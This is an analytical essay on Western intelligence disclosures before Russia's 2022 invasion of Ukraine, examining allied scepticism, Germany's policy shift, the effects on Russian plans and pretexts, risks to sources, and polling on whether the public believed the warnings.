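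Others in his government took the threat more seriously. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly in November that his agency's estimate of the timing nearly matched the Americans'. In January its officers rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash, under cover of a training exercise. The army's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted martial law so that he could move troops. Without it, he could do little more than hold table-top exercises. Even the soldiers who expected a war mostly misjudged where the main attack would come. Ukrainian assessments put it in Donbas and treated the forces north of Kyiv as a diversion, as the Poles did. Gustafson and colleagues write that Russia was able to begin its northern assault with a twelve-to-one advantage in troops.

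On 22 February Ukraine's security council rejected martial law and chose a state of emergency. Later that day its secretary gave Zelensky a top-secret report of a direct threat to his life. The report seems to have made an impression, because the next day he told the visiting presidents of Poland and Lithuania that they might not see him alive again. Most of the cabinet still went to bed that night without knowing what was coming. Oleksiy Reznikov, the defence minister, had set his alarm for six to catch a flight to the front line in Donbas, but Zaluzhny woke him at four.

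### The sources of disbelief

Officials most readily cite the Iraq war to explain why allies doubted the warnings. A European foreign minister told Walker about a heated conversation with Blinken in which the minister brought up 2003 and said, "back then I was one of those who believed you". John Foreman, then Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, tried every fortnight to persuade colleagues from other NATO embassies and blamed his failure on the legacy of Iraq. Some Europeans also held it against Washington that, a few months earlier, it had badly overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive.

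The American error over Iraq in 2003 explains less of the allies' doubt than this testimony suggests. It gave officials a reason to discount American claims, but the French did not dispute the American troop counts, and the Polish objection was about fuel and conscripts in Belarus. Citing Iraq may also be comfortable, since it shifts some of the blame for Europe's error in 2022 to the United States.

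A second difficulty was that the Americans and British hid where their most sensitive intelligence came from. "You have to take our word for it," they told the foreign minister who remembered 2003. Much of the key material seems to have been satellite imagery and intercepts, and two of Walker's sources pointed to intercepts from the Russian general staff's planning directorate. Sharing this material with 30 governments would have risked losing the sources. Dylan and Maguire add that the French were suspicious because the effort was meant to influence them.

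But the most important cause was probably that European analysts thought Putin was broadly rational and so would not try a plan they expected to fail. A British defence intelligence official said the Europeans began from "Why would he?" and the British from "Why wouldn't he?" A Western service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight. The Europeans thought this far too low, and pointed out that even 10 percent was four million people, many more than the assembled force could handle.

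Intelligence analysts call this mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary weighs costs as you would. Institutions encourage it too, because, as the historian Huw Dylan told Walker, an analyst who predicts something momentous has more to answer for if it doesn't happen. The Americans had also been wrong about dates. Before the false alarm of mid-February, officials had thought an invasion likely on 20 January. Each time a date passed without an invasion, the sceptics must have felt a little more confident.

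Fear of panic also gave Zelensky a reason not to repeat the warnings, even if he believed them. He thought that public talk of war could wreck the economy and bring down the state before Russia invaded, and he suspected that this was Putin's real plan. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". Estimates of the economic cost of the scare ran to more than $15 billion. Jones presents him as a leader balancing two risks. Walker's sources mostly say that he also didn't believe the warnings, and their evidence is stronger. In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a Chechen commander in Belarus reporting that his men would soon be in Kyiv. A well-informed source said that Zelensky was shown the recording and was still not convinced.

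Some of Zelensky's confidence came from Andriy Yermak, his chief of staff, who thought Russia preferred deniable operations to open war. Yermak often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, the Kremlin official in charge of Ukraine policy. If Kozak told him that the invasion scare was absurd, Kozak probably believed it, since Putin had kept the plan from Kozak too. Good access to the Russian government could therefore make a person's judgment less accurate.

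The doubters also relied on one another. At NATO, sceptics pointed out that even the Ukrainians had doubts. In Kyiv, according to a senior Ukrainian official, the French and Germans were telling Zelensky that the warnings were nonsense. Each side could treat the other's scepticism as independent evidence, even though it had partly caused that scepticism itself.

### Would more evidence have helped?

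Jake Sullivan told Walker that the evidence the Americans presented was "overwhelming", that they held back nothing that would have made the difference, and that the Europeans "were just seized with the conviction that this simply made no sense". Those who received the warnings complained that they were asked to take too much on trust. Jones writes that when Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed American officials for details in mid-November, they offered none. According to LRT, officials in Kyiv said they got no proof until the last four or five days before the invasion.

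The Chechen recording supports Sullivan. Ukraine had collected it itself, so nobody had to trust the CIA, but it still made no difference to Zelensky. The French case also supports him, since Paris agreed about the troops but drew the opposite conclusion. But new intelligence did help change minds in Warsaw, and in Paris on the last evening before the invasion. That intelligence came late and concerned what particular units were doing, and most of it could not have existed in November.

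The allies wanted proof that Putin had decided to attack, and in December the Americans did not have it. They did have detailed Russian planning for a new political order in Ukraine, which is better evidence of an intention to take Kyiv than a count of tanks. It isn't clear how much of that planning the French and Germans saw in its original form. Sullivan's claim is probably right about most of the doubters, but he can't show it without releasing what he withheld.

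Washington could also have supported its warning without exposing a source by sending better weapons. Zelensky reasoned that the Americans would have been sending them if the danger were so urgent. Reznikov asked for them at the Pentagon in November and was firmly refused. He compared the American response to pitying a neighbour who has three days to live but not buying him expensive medicine. American officials thought heavy weapons would be wasted because they believed their own warning, but to the Ukrainians the refusal suggested that they did not believe it very strongly.

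### Agreeing to plan

After a month of briefings and phone calls, Jones writes, the Americans and the unconvinced allies agreed to differ about the intelligence and to begin planning in case it was right. Under the bargain Sullivan described to the Washington Post, the United States would take diplomacy with Moscow seriously if the allies did the same with planning for sanctions and troop deployments. Biden held a two-hour video call with Putin on 7 December partly to show Paris and Berlin that he was keeping his side of the bargain.

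The deal was sensible because governments didn't have to agree on how likely an invasion was. Even a government that put the chance at one in ten could justify a few weeks of staff work as a precaution, particularly after 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea before NATO could respond. If Putin backed down, the sceptics would have lost only that staff time.

NATO's planners could work in private, but Ukraine could not call up reservists or move brigades without everyone noticing, including Putin. Zelensky worried that mobilization would let Moscow claim that Ukraine was looking for a fight. On the last evening before the invasion, Zaluzhny's staff mined the sea approaches to Odesa and moved some units without authority. One general said they could have faced court cases if Russia had not invaded. On 18 February a Western official had privately briefed Budanov for three hours on the Russian plan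 for Hostomel, which helped the Ukrainians set up some last-minute defences.

Ukrainians still disagree about whether Zelensky's calm was a mistake. Zaluzhny says Ukraine should have declared martial law in January, or February at the latest, and that poor preparation did the country great harm. But a general in military intelligence told Walker that an early alarm would have sent millions fleeing and probably caused the country to collapse. Neither is a neutral witness, and Zaluzhny may one day run against Zelensky for president.

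### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The American and British agencies foresaw the attack but badly misjudged how it would go. Haines said they expected Russia to take Kyiv in a couple of weeks. Ukraine's security council secretary recalled being told that the country would fall in four or five days. The two governments were preparing to support partisans against a Russian occupation, with Ukraine's government in exile or holding a strip of territory in the west. They assumed that Zelensky would flee or be killed.

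Biden's advisers told him in October 2021 that Ukraine would resist, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not doubt it. But they thought Russia would win because of its advantage in numbers and weapons. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and later called that "a bad assessment".

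The agencies misjudged how the war would go partly because they had penetrated Russian planning so well. They read what Russian officers wrote about their own forces, and Russian officers exaggerate. An American official told Walker that they had no general on the payroll who would admit to never having written an honest report. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that analysts were also overcorrecting for Afghanistan, where they had been too optimistic about a partner's army. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes half the error to misjudging the two armies and half to Russia's failure to fight as anyone had expected. For instance, Moscow left Ukraine's power and phone networks running because it expected to use them itself within days.

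European services cite all this in their own defence. One official told Walker that they had not believed in the invasion because the idea of walking into Kyiv and installing a puppet government was "completely insane", and that it had proved to be so. The point is fair but limited. The French forecast of monstrous losses was better than any made in Washington. By August 2023, American officials were privately putting Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

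But this defence fails because an intelligence service also has to judge what the adversary believes. A leader may go ahead with a plan that is bound to fail if he thinks it will work. The Russian estimate that only one Ukrainian in ten would fight should have worried anyone who read it, because it meant that Moscow was relying on a fantasy. The Europeans' low opinion of the plan was also a reason to arm Ukraine, since it implied that Ukraine had a real chance of defending itself. Yet Germany, which shared that opinion, was refusing to send weapons.

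### What moved Germany

Officials have since given the disclosures much of the credit for the coalition against Russia. Burns said allied leaders had told him that the credibility of American intelligence "helped cement the solidarity of the Alliance". Germany is a good test of this claim because few governments changed course so far or so fast.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz took office on 8 December 2021, five days after the first planned American release of intelligence. Dylan and Maguire write that in December and early January the new coalition wanted a fresh start with Moscow and described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a private business matter. By mid-February, when Washington and London were exposing Russian plans almost daily, Scholz was warning of "serious consequences" and dismissing Russia's talk of genocide in Donbas as "ridiculous".

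The timing suggests that the releases had some effect. If publication added anything to the classified briefings, it was the pressure from parliament and the press that Dylan and Maguire describe, because the German government can hardly have learned anything new from the releases. One European official told Walker that allies would get a classified briefing and read the exact same information in the New York Times a few hours later.

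Scholz was under other pressure too, though, and might have hardened his tone without the declassified intelligence. Chatham House's *Limited expectations as Scholz heads to Kyiv and Moscow* (2022), published ten days before the invasion, described a government unprepared for its first foreign policy test, with Scholz's Social Democrats and the Greens divided over Russia. It said Berlin's approach was improving after heavy criticism. In a column from the same month, Sauerbrey described Ukrainian legislators holding up the flags of countries that had sent help, with Germany's missing. Germany also seemed to be blocking Estonia from passing on weapons that Germany had previously sold.

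Germany's position changed mostly in tone. When Scholz visited Washington in early February, the press was preoccupied with his refusal to say "Nord Stream 2". Hoff (2022), in *From Washington to Moscow*, noted this with some impatience and thought the chancellor was doing better than his critics allowed. But before the invasion DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, judged that the government had largely continued Angela Merkel's policy on Russia and Ukraine. After three months of private briefings and ten weeks of public releases, Germany still would not send weapons or openly threaten to cancel the pipeline.

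Russia recognized the two separatist regions on 21 February, and the next day Germany suspended the certification of Nord Stream 2. Russia invaded on the 24th. Kieninger recounts in *The World as It Is* that Germany agreed on the 26th to send anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons, and that in a speech on the 27th Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces and promised to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. Germany's defence budget the year before had been €47 billion. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Experts React* wrote that the speech would have been "unthinkable even a month ago". A month before the speech, the American warnings had already been public for weeks.

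The invasion explains most of this. Rácz, in an analysis for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, writes that the war made Berlin cross its red lines on sanctions, the pipeline and weapons. The Soufan Center, a research group in New York, credits Putin with unifying NATO. The pipeline decision actually came before the full-scale attack, but Berlin was still responding to Russia's actions rather than to Washington's disclosures.

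Advance planning probably explains some of the speed. Over the winter, the US Treasury had been working out sanctions that would hurt Russia while sparing allies as far as possible, and the allies had agreed to prepare their part. That agreement was the main achievement of the private briefings, which had failed to convince Paris or Berlin that the invasion was coming. None of the accounts describes similar preparation for German arms deliveries or the €100 billion fund, which seem to have been decided that week.

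The warnings may also have had a delayed effect. Marina Henke, a professor at Berlin's Hertie School, argued that guilt and shame at having trusted Putin and misread the situation contributed to Germany's change of policy, according to the school's summary of an article for the Washington Post. German politicians had more reason to feel ashamed because their allies had told them, in private and then in the newspapers, what was going to happen. This link to the warnings is speculative, and any such effect depended on the full-scale invasion taking place. If Putin had sent troops only into Donbas, as many of the sceptics expected, Washington would have had its sanctions plans ready but would still have had to persuade divided allies.

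## What the disclosures achieved against Russia and what they cost

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 largely as the Americans had said it would. It had nearly 200,000 troops around Ukraine and attacked from several sides. The Associated Press wrote that day, in a report carried by NBC Washington, that people could debate for years whether the warnings had delayed or limited Putin's plans. The question is hard to settle because each claim of success depends on what Russia would have done if Washington and London had kept quiet.

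### Deterrence

The releases did not deter Putin. Riemer (2022) doubts that deterrence was the aim. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* argues that governments planning to fight for Ukraine would have saved their best sources for the fighting, so publishing showed that they would not fight. But Boris Johnson and Ned Price both gave deterrence as a purpose at the time, so Riemer's argument better explains why deterrence failed. Biden had ruled out using American forces, and Jones writes that Putin thought Russia could bear the sanctions and win quickly.

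Publicity could have stopped the invasion only if Putin was undecided, or cared more about surprise and his reputation abroad than about Ukraine. According to Shaun Walker's investigation in the Taipei Times, CIA analysts who later reviewed the evidence thought he had most likely made up his mind in the first half of 2020, though they never established this for certain. If they were right, the releases would have had to reverse a decision at least 18 months old. American officials were still saying in January 2022 that he had not decided. Both could be true if he had settled on the goal but not yet given the order.

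An earlier private warning seemed at first to work. In April 2021 the Americans learned that Putin might use a speech on the 21st to make the case for military action. Biden phoned him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced that its exercises near Ukraine were over. But Putin hardly mentioned Ukraine when he and Biden met in June, and Walker concludes that Putin had already decided on war.

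One case can't support the claim by Gustafson and colleagues that releasing information "can never" be part of a strategy to deter an attack. Jones cites the military scholar Bettina Renz, who argues that the West had no strategy for deterring an invasion of Ukraine and was managing a crisis by late 2021. The disclosures accompanied threats that Putin had already discounted, so the disclosures' failure to deter him is weak evidence of how they would work alongside a threat he feared.

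### Delay and disruption

On the day of the invasion, Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence agencies had managed to "push the Russian timeline back". Mike Turner, the senior Republican on the House committee, also thought the releases had slowed Putin. The Associated Press report gives no evidence from either of them. Jones agrees that there was a delay and explains it using the ideas of John Boyd, an American air force colonel who argued that acting faster than opponents can confuse them and force them to rework their plans. Boyd's theory offers a possible explanation for a delay but isn't evidence that one occurred.

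The disclosures could have delayed the invasion only if Russia was ready to attack earlier and held back because of the publicity. The build-up suggests that it was not ready. Riemer puts the Russian force at about 140,000 in early February and 150,000 after the middle of the month. Estonia's intelligence service had expected Russia to be ready from the second half of February, which is when it attacked. The Winter Olympics may also explain the timing. Dylan and Maguire mention a Western intelligence report that China had asked Russia to wait until after the Games, which ended on 20 February.

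The Americans wrongly predicted attacks on 20 January and 16 February. Those errors don't show that publicity postponed an invasion, since every mistaken forecast would then count as a success. Riemer even allows that disclosure may have hastened the invasion.

There is better evidence that the releases alarmed people in Moscow. According to Jones, American intercepts picked up Russian intelligence and military personnel disturbed that Washington had revealed their plans. This evidence comes from the government that ran the campaign, and it does not show that Russia changed its plans. The American forecast from December was still broadly accurate in February, which would be unlikely if publication had forced the Russian general staff to start planning again.

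In March 2022 Riemer suggested that reported arrests of senior Russian intelligence officials might be a sign of the distrust the disclosures had created. But Gustafson and colleagues attribute a purge reported soon afterwards to the unreliable and overly optimistic reports that intelligence officers had sent Putin about Ukraine. They cite Christo Grozev of Bellingcat, who said Putin had sacked more than 150 officers in early April, including Sergei Beseda, the head of the FSB's Fifth Service.

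That is the simpler explanation, because Russia's army had just discovered how wrong the reports were. The army's early failures can also be explained without the disclosures. Gustafson and colleagues describe a force that had supplies for about four days and had not destroyed Ukraine's air defences before it sent in airborne troops.

### The pretexts

Riemer writes that exposure "apparently" led Russia to cancel some covert operations, and Huminski writes that it "may have prevented" planned provocations. Exposure had this effect only if Russia intended to carry out the plots and dropped them because they had become public.

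The plan to install a friendly government in Kyiv is poor evidence that disclosure worked, because Russia never took the city and so never had the chance to put Yevhen Murayev or anyone else in power there. Riemer nevertheless counts the plan among the operations that exposure seems to have stopped or changed.

The plots in eastern Ukraine are a better test, because Russia and the separatists did stage incidents there. Dylan and Maguire mention false stories of Ukrainian attacks on the separatist republics and of American mercenaries bringing in chemical weapons. On 18 February the separatist leaders released videos announcing an emergency evacuation, but the metadata showed that the videos were two days old. On 22 February separatist authorities displayed burned bodies and blamed a Ukrainian roadside bomb. Forensic experts consulted by Bellingcat said that cuts in one of the skulls looked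 like autopsy cuts.

The scene with the bodies resembles a smaller version of the film Price described on 3 February, with its staged explosions and corpses. It makes the American claim more believable, since somebody on the Russian side was apparently willing to use corpses as props. But it is also evidence against the idea that exposure stopped such plots. Perhaps the Russians abandoned a polished film and improvised something cruder, though there is no public evidence of this.

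The film never appeared. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, asked whether Moscow had decided against it after the Americans exposed the plan, or whether the intelligence was wrong. Price had called the film one option among several, so the Kremlin may have chosen another. Huminski also allows that Russia may not have needed a provocation. The public would see no film in any of these cases.

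Unless exposure always stops a plot, the film's absence is slight evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 warnings like this one concern real plots, and the plotters go ahead despite exposure in 20 of those cases. Nothing happens after the other 80 warnings, of which 40 were about real plots and 40 were wrong. Someone who began by giving the warning a 60 percent chance of being right should now give it 50 percent. A Russian order cancelling the film, some of its footage, or testimony from one of the actors would be much stronger evidence that the plot was real.

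### Russia's story of the war

The warnings could also have made Russia's justification less believable without preventing anything. When Putin invaded, he claimed to be protecting the people of the two separatist territories. His justification did not depend on any single staged attack, and Western governments rejected it at once.

The disclosures deserve credit for the West's rejection of Putin's claim to be defending Donbas only if Western audiences would otherwise have taken it seriously. In 2014 Russia's unmarked soldiers had left people unsure what was happening, but in 2022 Russia fired missiles at cities across Ukraine and sent armoured columns towards Kyiv. Even without a warning, few people in the West would probably have seen this as a defence of Donbas. The warnings probably affected how quickly governments responded more than whom they blamed.

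Independent researchers also exposed many of the fakes. Dylan and Maguire write that these researchers needed little government intelligence once they began checking Russian material, though the official warnings may have made them more alert.

Huminski judges the effort "markedly less successful" outside the West and is especially concerned about China and India. On 2 March the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore the invasion, but China and India were among the 35 countries that abstained. By then the main American warning had come true, so doubts about its accuracy can hardly explain those two abstentions. Both countries had close relations with Moscow. According to Just Security, Russians were the main audience for the stories of Ukrainian aggression. Briefings in Washington could do little about what Russian television showed them.

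The political scientist Amy Zegart takes a more favourable view in Foreign Affairs' *Open Secrets*, calling the strategy "very effective" because it got the truth out before the lies, helped Washington rally its allies, and left Putin wondering who in his government had been compromised. Huminski also thinks the effort to persuade allies succeeded, but he leaves open how far the releases deterred Russia and warns that counterfactuals are hard to prove. Riemer concludes that disclosure has limited power against a determined adversary, as Riemer and Sobelman (2023) also acknowledge in *Coercive Disclosure*.

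Riemer and Zegart reach different conclusions, but both credit the disclosures with helping to unite the West, and Zegart doesn't claim that they stopped Putin. Zegart gives most weight to what the allies did, while Riemer looks first at whether the releases changed Russia's behaviour. Riemer's view fits the evidence about Russia better, though even Riemer probably gives the disclosures too much credit for the cancelled plots.

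### "Faux transparency"

A Just Security article criticized the disclosures as "faux transparency". It noted that officials had sometimes published satellite pictures to support their claims about troops, but had published no evidence that anyone could check to support their claims about alleged plots to create a pretext. When the reporter Matt Lee pressed Price about the film, Price said he had already delivered the evidence, and later suggested that Lee might prefer to "find solace in information that the Russians are putting out". The article objected that this left the public to choose between believing Washington blindly and siding with Putin.

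The article also gave an example of what can go wrong. In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, German intelligence published evidence of "Operation Horseshoe", an alleged Yugoslav plan for ethnic cleansing that was later largely debunked. As a remedy, the article proposed "open verification", in which investigators present their claims in a form that others can examine. It took the principle from Eyal Weizman, the founder of the research group Forensic Architecture. The article argued that officials should at least support their assessments with public material where it exists.

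Russia's invasion confirmed the claims about the size of its force and its plan for a large offensive, which had drawn the most doubt in Europe. It did not show that saboteurs were waiting in eastern Ukraine in January, that anyone planned the film, or that Moscow was considering Murayev. The invasion gives some reason to trust the same agencies about the plots, but those claims may have come from different and weaker sources. The agencies also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

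The gap matters because the claims that nobody could check also added the most to public knowledge. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, observed that the disclosures were remarkable because they added allegations about Putin's strategy and intentions to what outsiders could already see of his forces.

Just Security's remedy would have helped less with the plots than with the troops, because satellites cannot photograph a plan to make a film. Huminski doubts that open-source researchers will ever be able to discern the Kremlin's intentions. If the only evidence was an intercept, the government had to reveal it, ask the public to trust its claim, or say nothing. It could still have told the public how confident its analysts were and how far the plan had advanced. Huminski quotes the Butler review, Britain's 2004 inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, which said that governments using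 intelligence in public debate must explain "its uses and limitations".

### Damage to sources

Nobody has publicly identified an agent or an intercept that the United States or Britain lost because of the pre-invasion releases. Huminski thinks the releases were specific enough to show that the Americans had either well-placed agents or access to Russian communications, and that Moscow has undoubtedly looked for the leaks, or will. Riemer adds that a government with a reputation for endangering its sources may find it harder to recruit new ones, an effect that would take years to appear.

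Some evidence suggests that the damage was limited. One person who saw the intelligence told Walker, "No human source detected." Disclosing intelligence from satellites and intercepts does not expose an informant to arrest, although Russia can respond by changing its codes. The United States also kept some access to Russian communications. Jones reports that in October 2022 it intercepted a message from General Sergei Surovikin, the Russian commander in Ukraine, about the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

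But the lack of reported losses is weak evidence that none occurred, because an agency that loses a source rarely announces it and may not know why the source went quiet. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited intercepts to justify bombing Libya. Dylan and Maguire write that this may have made Iran suspicious of its own Swiss encryption machines, which were the same kind as Libya's and whose messages the Americans could read. The disclosure about Libya therefore endangered American access to Iran's messages.

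Any loss of intelligence sources in Russia would also be hard to trace to the public releases. The Americans gave Kyiv more detailed warnings in private, and Russian agents inside Ukraine's security services could have passed them on. Some Russian units would have changed their communications anyway once the fighting began.

Burton Gerber's fear that Putin might plant false threats had a precedent. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that a country he did not name had fed the Americans false information after they published intelligence from secret sources. False information would be worse than a lost source, because the Americans would go on believing it.

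### False alarms

On 13 February an anonymous senior American official said Putin would give the order to attack on Wednesday the 16th. No attack came that day. Moscow, which had dismissed the warnings as anti-Russian hysteria, had just announced its false withdrawal, and for about a week outsiders could not tell whether Putin had changed his mind, had been bluffing, or was not ready. If he had then sent his troops home, publishing the warnings might have made them false.

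The Americans made this problem worse by naming dates. Jones writes that when the attack didn't come as predicted, the administration gave a vaguer range and eventually stopped giving dates. Gustafson and colleagues quote Cynthia Grabo, an authority on warning intelligence, who noted that once troops are in position, a government can wait until a few hours before an attack to order it. An agency that understands the preparations very well can therefore still get the date wrong.

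Estonia's service avoided the problem by forecasting when Russian forces would be ready and adding that the attack would then need only a political decision. Such a forecast can be right even if the attack never comes, and outsiders can check part of it by watching the troops. But it is less useful to an embassy deciding when to evacuate.

### Escalation and political misuse

Some critics argued that by announcing Putin's plans the Americans had left him no way to back down. Riemer answers that if Putin was bluffing, the warnings made his threat more credible and gave him a chance to trade it for concessions, and that if he was determined to invade, the warnings were not the reason. Putin could also have backed down easily by completing the withdrawal that Russia announced on 15 February and mocking the Americans as hysterical.

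Still, governments sometimes keep an adversary's secrets for good reason. Dylan and Maguire recall that President Harry Truman knew Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea but did not expose them, because a public accusation would have increased the pressure for a wider war. In a shorter article, *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public*, they add that Singapore avoids publicly naming China's covert influence operations for fear of making matters worse.

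That danger was smaller before the invasion, since the releases concerned an attack on a country the United States had said it would not fight for. It grew once the war began and unauthorized leaks described how American intelligence was helping Ukraine kill Russian generals. Biden reportedly told his intelligence chiefs that the leaks had to stop "before we end up in an unintended war with Russia".

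Huminski worries more that success will encourage politicians to demand more releases and to choose the ones that suit their policies. He credits the Biden administration with understanding the limits of intelligence, but a later administration might not. There is little sign that the White House exaggerated its main warning before the invasion. Its statements that Putin had not yet decided to invade weakened the case for urgent action, and they matched the CIA's classified reports.

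Standards seem to have slipped later. Gustafson and colleagues report that analysts had only low or medium confidence in the intelligence behind some subsequent releases. One official said, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about ..." and added that getting ahead of Putin before he acted mattered more. This is hard to reconcile with John Kirby's statement that releases had to rest on high-confidence assessments. The public usually could not tell which standard an American release had met.

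## Polls and experiments on whether publics believe disclosed intelligence

In the weeks before the invasion, far more people in the United States and western Europe expected Russia to attack Ukraine than ruled it out. Ukrainians were divided in January and, by one measure, mostly unconvinced in February. We can't tell from the polls how much of this belief came from published intelligence, because respondents had also seen pictures of the troops. Experiments can isolate the effect of a claim, but the few that exist have mixed results. People tend to think better of information when they believe it is secret. But in four large countries outside the Western bloc, hearing the United States accuse Russia made people slightly less likely to believe the accusation.

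### Who expected an invasion

The broadest European survey is in *The crisis of European security* (2022), from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. Between 21 and 30 January, ECFR asked 5,529 people in seven EU countries whether Russia was likely to invade Ukraine again in 2022. The share who thought so was 73 percent in Poland, 64 in Romania, 55 in Sweden, 52 in Germany, and 51 in France and Italy. Finland was the only country without a majority, at 44 percent, but more people there expected an invasion than did not.

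About half of the French and German public expected an invasion, while many of their officials doubted the American warnings. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the reported question did not specify the size of the invasion. Someone who expected fighting only in Donbas could have answered yes, and so could many of the sceptical officials. Survey respondents also don't have to defend their forecasts afterwards.

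In its *EuroTrack* survey, the polling firm YouGov asked a similar question at about the same time but gave Russia two years to invade. The share who thought an invasion likely was 58 percent in Sweden, 53 in Denmark, 51 in Germany, 49 in Britain, 46 in Spain, 43 in France and 40 in Italy. No more than 28 percent in any country thought it unlikely. A longer period ought to produce higher figures, yet YouGov's were 8 points lower than ECFR's in France and 11 points lower in Italy. The two surveys probably differed in how they recruited people or offered a "don't know" option. Gaps of about ten points between surveys can arise for reasons unrelated to events.

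Wording had a similar effect in the United States. On 24 January YouGov (2022) asked 4,428 American adults, "Do you think Russia will invade Ukraine?" According to the MIT Center for International Studies' *US public prefers diplomacy over war on Ukraine*, 47 percent said yes, 15 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure. Over the next two days YouGov put the two-year question to 1,000 Americans in a *Daily Survey* (2022) on relations between Russia and Ukraine, and 62 percent called an invasion very or fairly likely.

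A Redfield and Wilton poll of 1,500 British adults, reported by The Spectator, found that 41 percent thought an invasion likely within a month and 21 percent thought it unlikely. Half said their government's actions had made no difference to the chance of an invasion, and the others who gave a view were split almost evenly on whether those actions had raised or lowered it.

In a YouGov poll of 1,500 Americans for The Economist, conducted between 19 and 22 February 2022, 53 percent said Russia would invade Ukraine, but only about 24 percent expected an invasion within a week. The second figure is calculated from two follow-up questions. YouGov asked those who expected an invasion whether it would happen within a month, and asked those who said yes whether it would happen within a week. Russia invaded two to five days after respondents answered.

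In January, much of western Europe believed an invasion was coming but was unwilling to bear the burdens of opposing it. ECFR asked whether defending Ukraine would be worth an economic downturn, higher energy prices, cyberattacks, refugees or Russian military action. Only in Poland, Romania and Sweden did the people willing to bear all the main burdens outnumber those who were not. French and German respondents were among the least willing. Governments that publish intelligence to build support for sanctions need people to accept such burdens as well as believe the forecast.

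### Ukraine's divided public

Ukrainians had the most at stake, and they were hearing their own government and the American one disagree. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) twice asked them whether they saw the Russian build-up as a real threat of invasion that winter or spring. From 13 to 16 December 2021, 49.2 percent said yes and 41.4 percent said no. On 20 and 21 January 2022, the figures were 48.1 and 39.1 percent (Interfax-Ukraine, *Nearly half of Ukrainians perceive Russian military buildup on border*, 2022).

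The White House warned about Russian saboteurs between the two surveys, but the share of Ukrainians who saw a real threat barely changed. DW reported that in the same weeks the Ukrainian government was telling the public that the threat was real but that it expected no invasion in the near future. The two messages may have offset each other, or most Ukrainians may have made up their minds over eight years of war and paid little attention to either.

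February polls found more doubt, partly because they asked about a large-scale invasion. The Gorshenin Institute surveyed Ukrainians from 2 to 14 February and found that 62.5 percent expected no such invasion and 20.4 percent expected one, according to Interfax's *Over 60% of Ukrainians do not believe in Russian invasion*. Only 4.4 percent were certain it would happen, while 29.2 percent were certain it would not.

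Interfax's *Total of 64% of Ukrainians confident Ukraine can repel Russian attack* (2022) reports that 19 percent of respondents to a Rating poll on 16 and 17 February thought an all-out invasion highly probable, down from 28 percent a few days earlier. An American official had named the 16th as the day of the attack. Of the poll results, this fall comes closest to measuring the harm done by naming a date. But Moscow had also announced a withdrawal on the 15th, which some Ukrainians may have believed.

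Ukrainians have since become much more critical of how their country prepared for the invasion. The share who told KIIS that Ukraine had prepared enough fell from 43 percent in May 2022 to 13 percent in February 2025, according to Odessa Journal's *KIIS* (2025). Many of the critics presumably had not expected a full-scale invasion themselves.

### Why the polls cannot isolate the releases

To measure how the disclosures affected opinion, a pollster would have to compare people who had heard the released intelligence with similar people who had heard only the other news about the crisis, and hardly anyone was in the second group. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, wrote that the public had an "exceptionally coherent" picture before the invasion, and part of it came from open-source reporting on Russian military activity. Someone who expected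 war in February might have been persuaded by Jake Sullivan's warnings or by videos of tanks being moved by train.

The wording and order of the poll questions make it harder to separate belief in the released intelligence from reactions to the troop build-up. KIIS asked Ukrainians how they interpreted the build-up, so the troops were part of the question. In late February, YouGov asked Americans how much they had heard about Russian troops moving towards the border, then immediately asked whether Russia would invade. Fifty-three percent had heard a lot about the troops and 34 percent a little. This order reminded respondents of the troops and may have nudged some towards saying yes. A question about the alleged propaganda film or the alleged plan to install Yevhen Murayev would have been more useful, because hardly anyone could have heard of those plots except through the releases.

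The timing of the disclosures does not show whether they changed public belief either. The American figure was 47 percent on 24 January. In a YouGov poll of 1,500 people from 12 to 15 February, 45 percent expected an invasion and 16 percent did not. Between those dates, officials had disclosed the blood supplies and the film plot and had told Americans to leave Ukraine. Belief did not rise during these most intense weeks of disclosure, but without the releases it might have fallen as weeks passed without an attack.

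The figure then rose to 53 percent in the poll of 19 to 22 February. Biden had said on the 17th that there was "every indication" of an invasion within days, and Putin recognized the separatist regions on the 21st, while YouGov was still interviewing. The 8-point rise is probably more than chance, but either event could have caused it.

### Trust in the people giving the warning

Some polls asked about the governments and agencies behind the warnings. From 18 to 21 February, AP-NORC (2022), a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,289 American adults. Only 23 percent had a great deal of confidence in the people running the intelligence agencies, the same share as in September 2020. A news report on the poll carried by PBS contrasted the government's effort to declassify intelligence with "widespread public skepticism" of the agencies. That phrase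 slightly overstates the result, because the 23 percent excludes people with only moderate confidence. Still, the poll showed no sign that eleven weeks of public releases had raised the agencies' standing.

Biden's ratings were poor too. In a Gallup (2022) survey from the first half of February, 36 percent of Americans, and only 11 percent of Republicans, approved of his handling of relations with Russia. Yet Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to expect an invasion, by 53 percent to 48 in YouGov's mid-February poll. Disliking the president evidently did not stop people from agreeing with his administration's forecast. Some Republicans may have expected an invasion because they thought Biden was weak, rather than because they trusted his administration.

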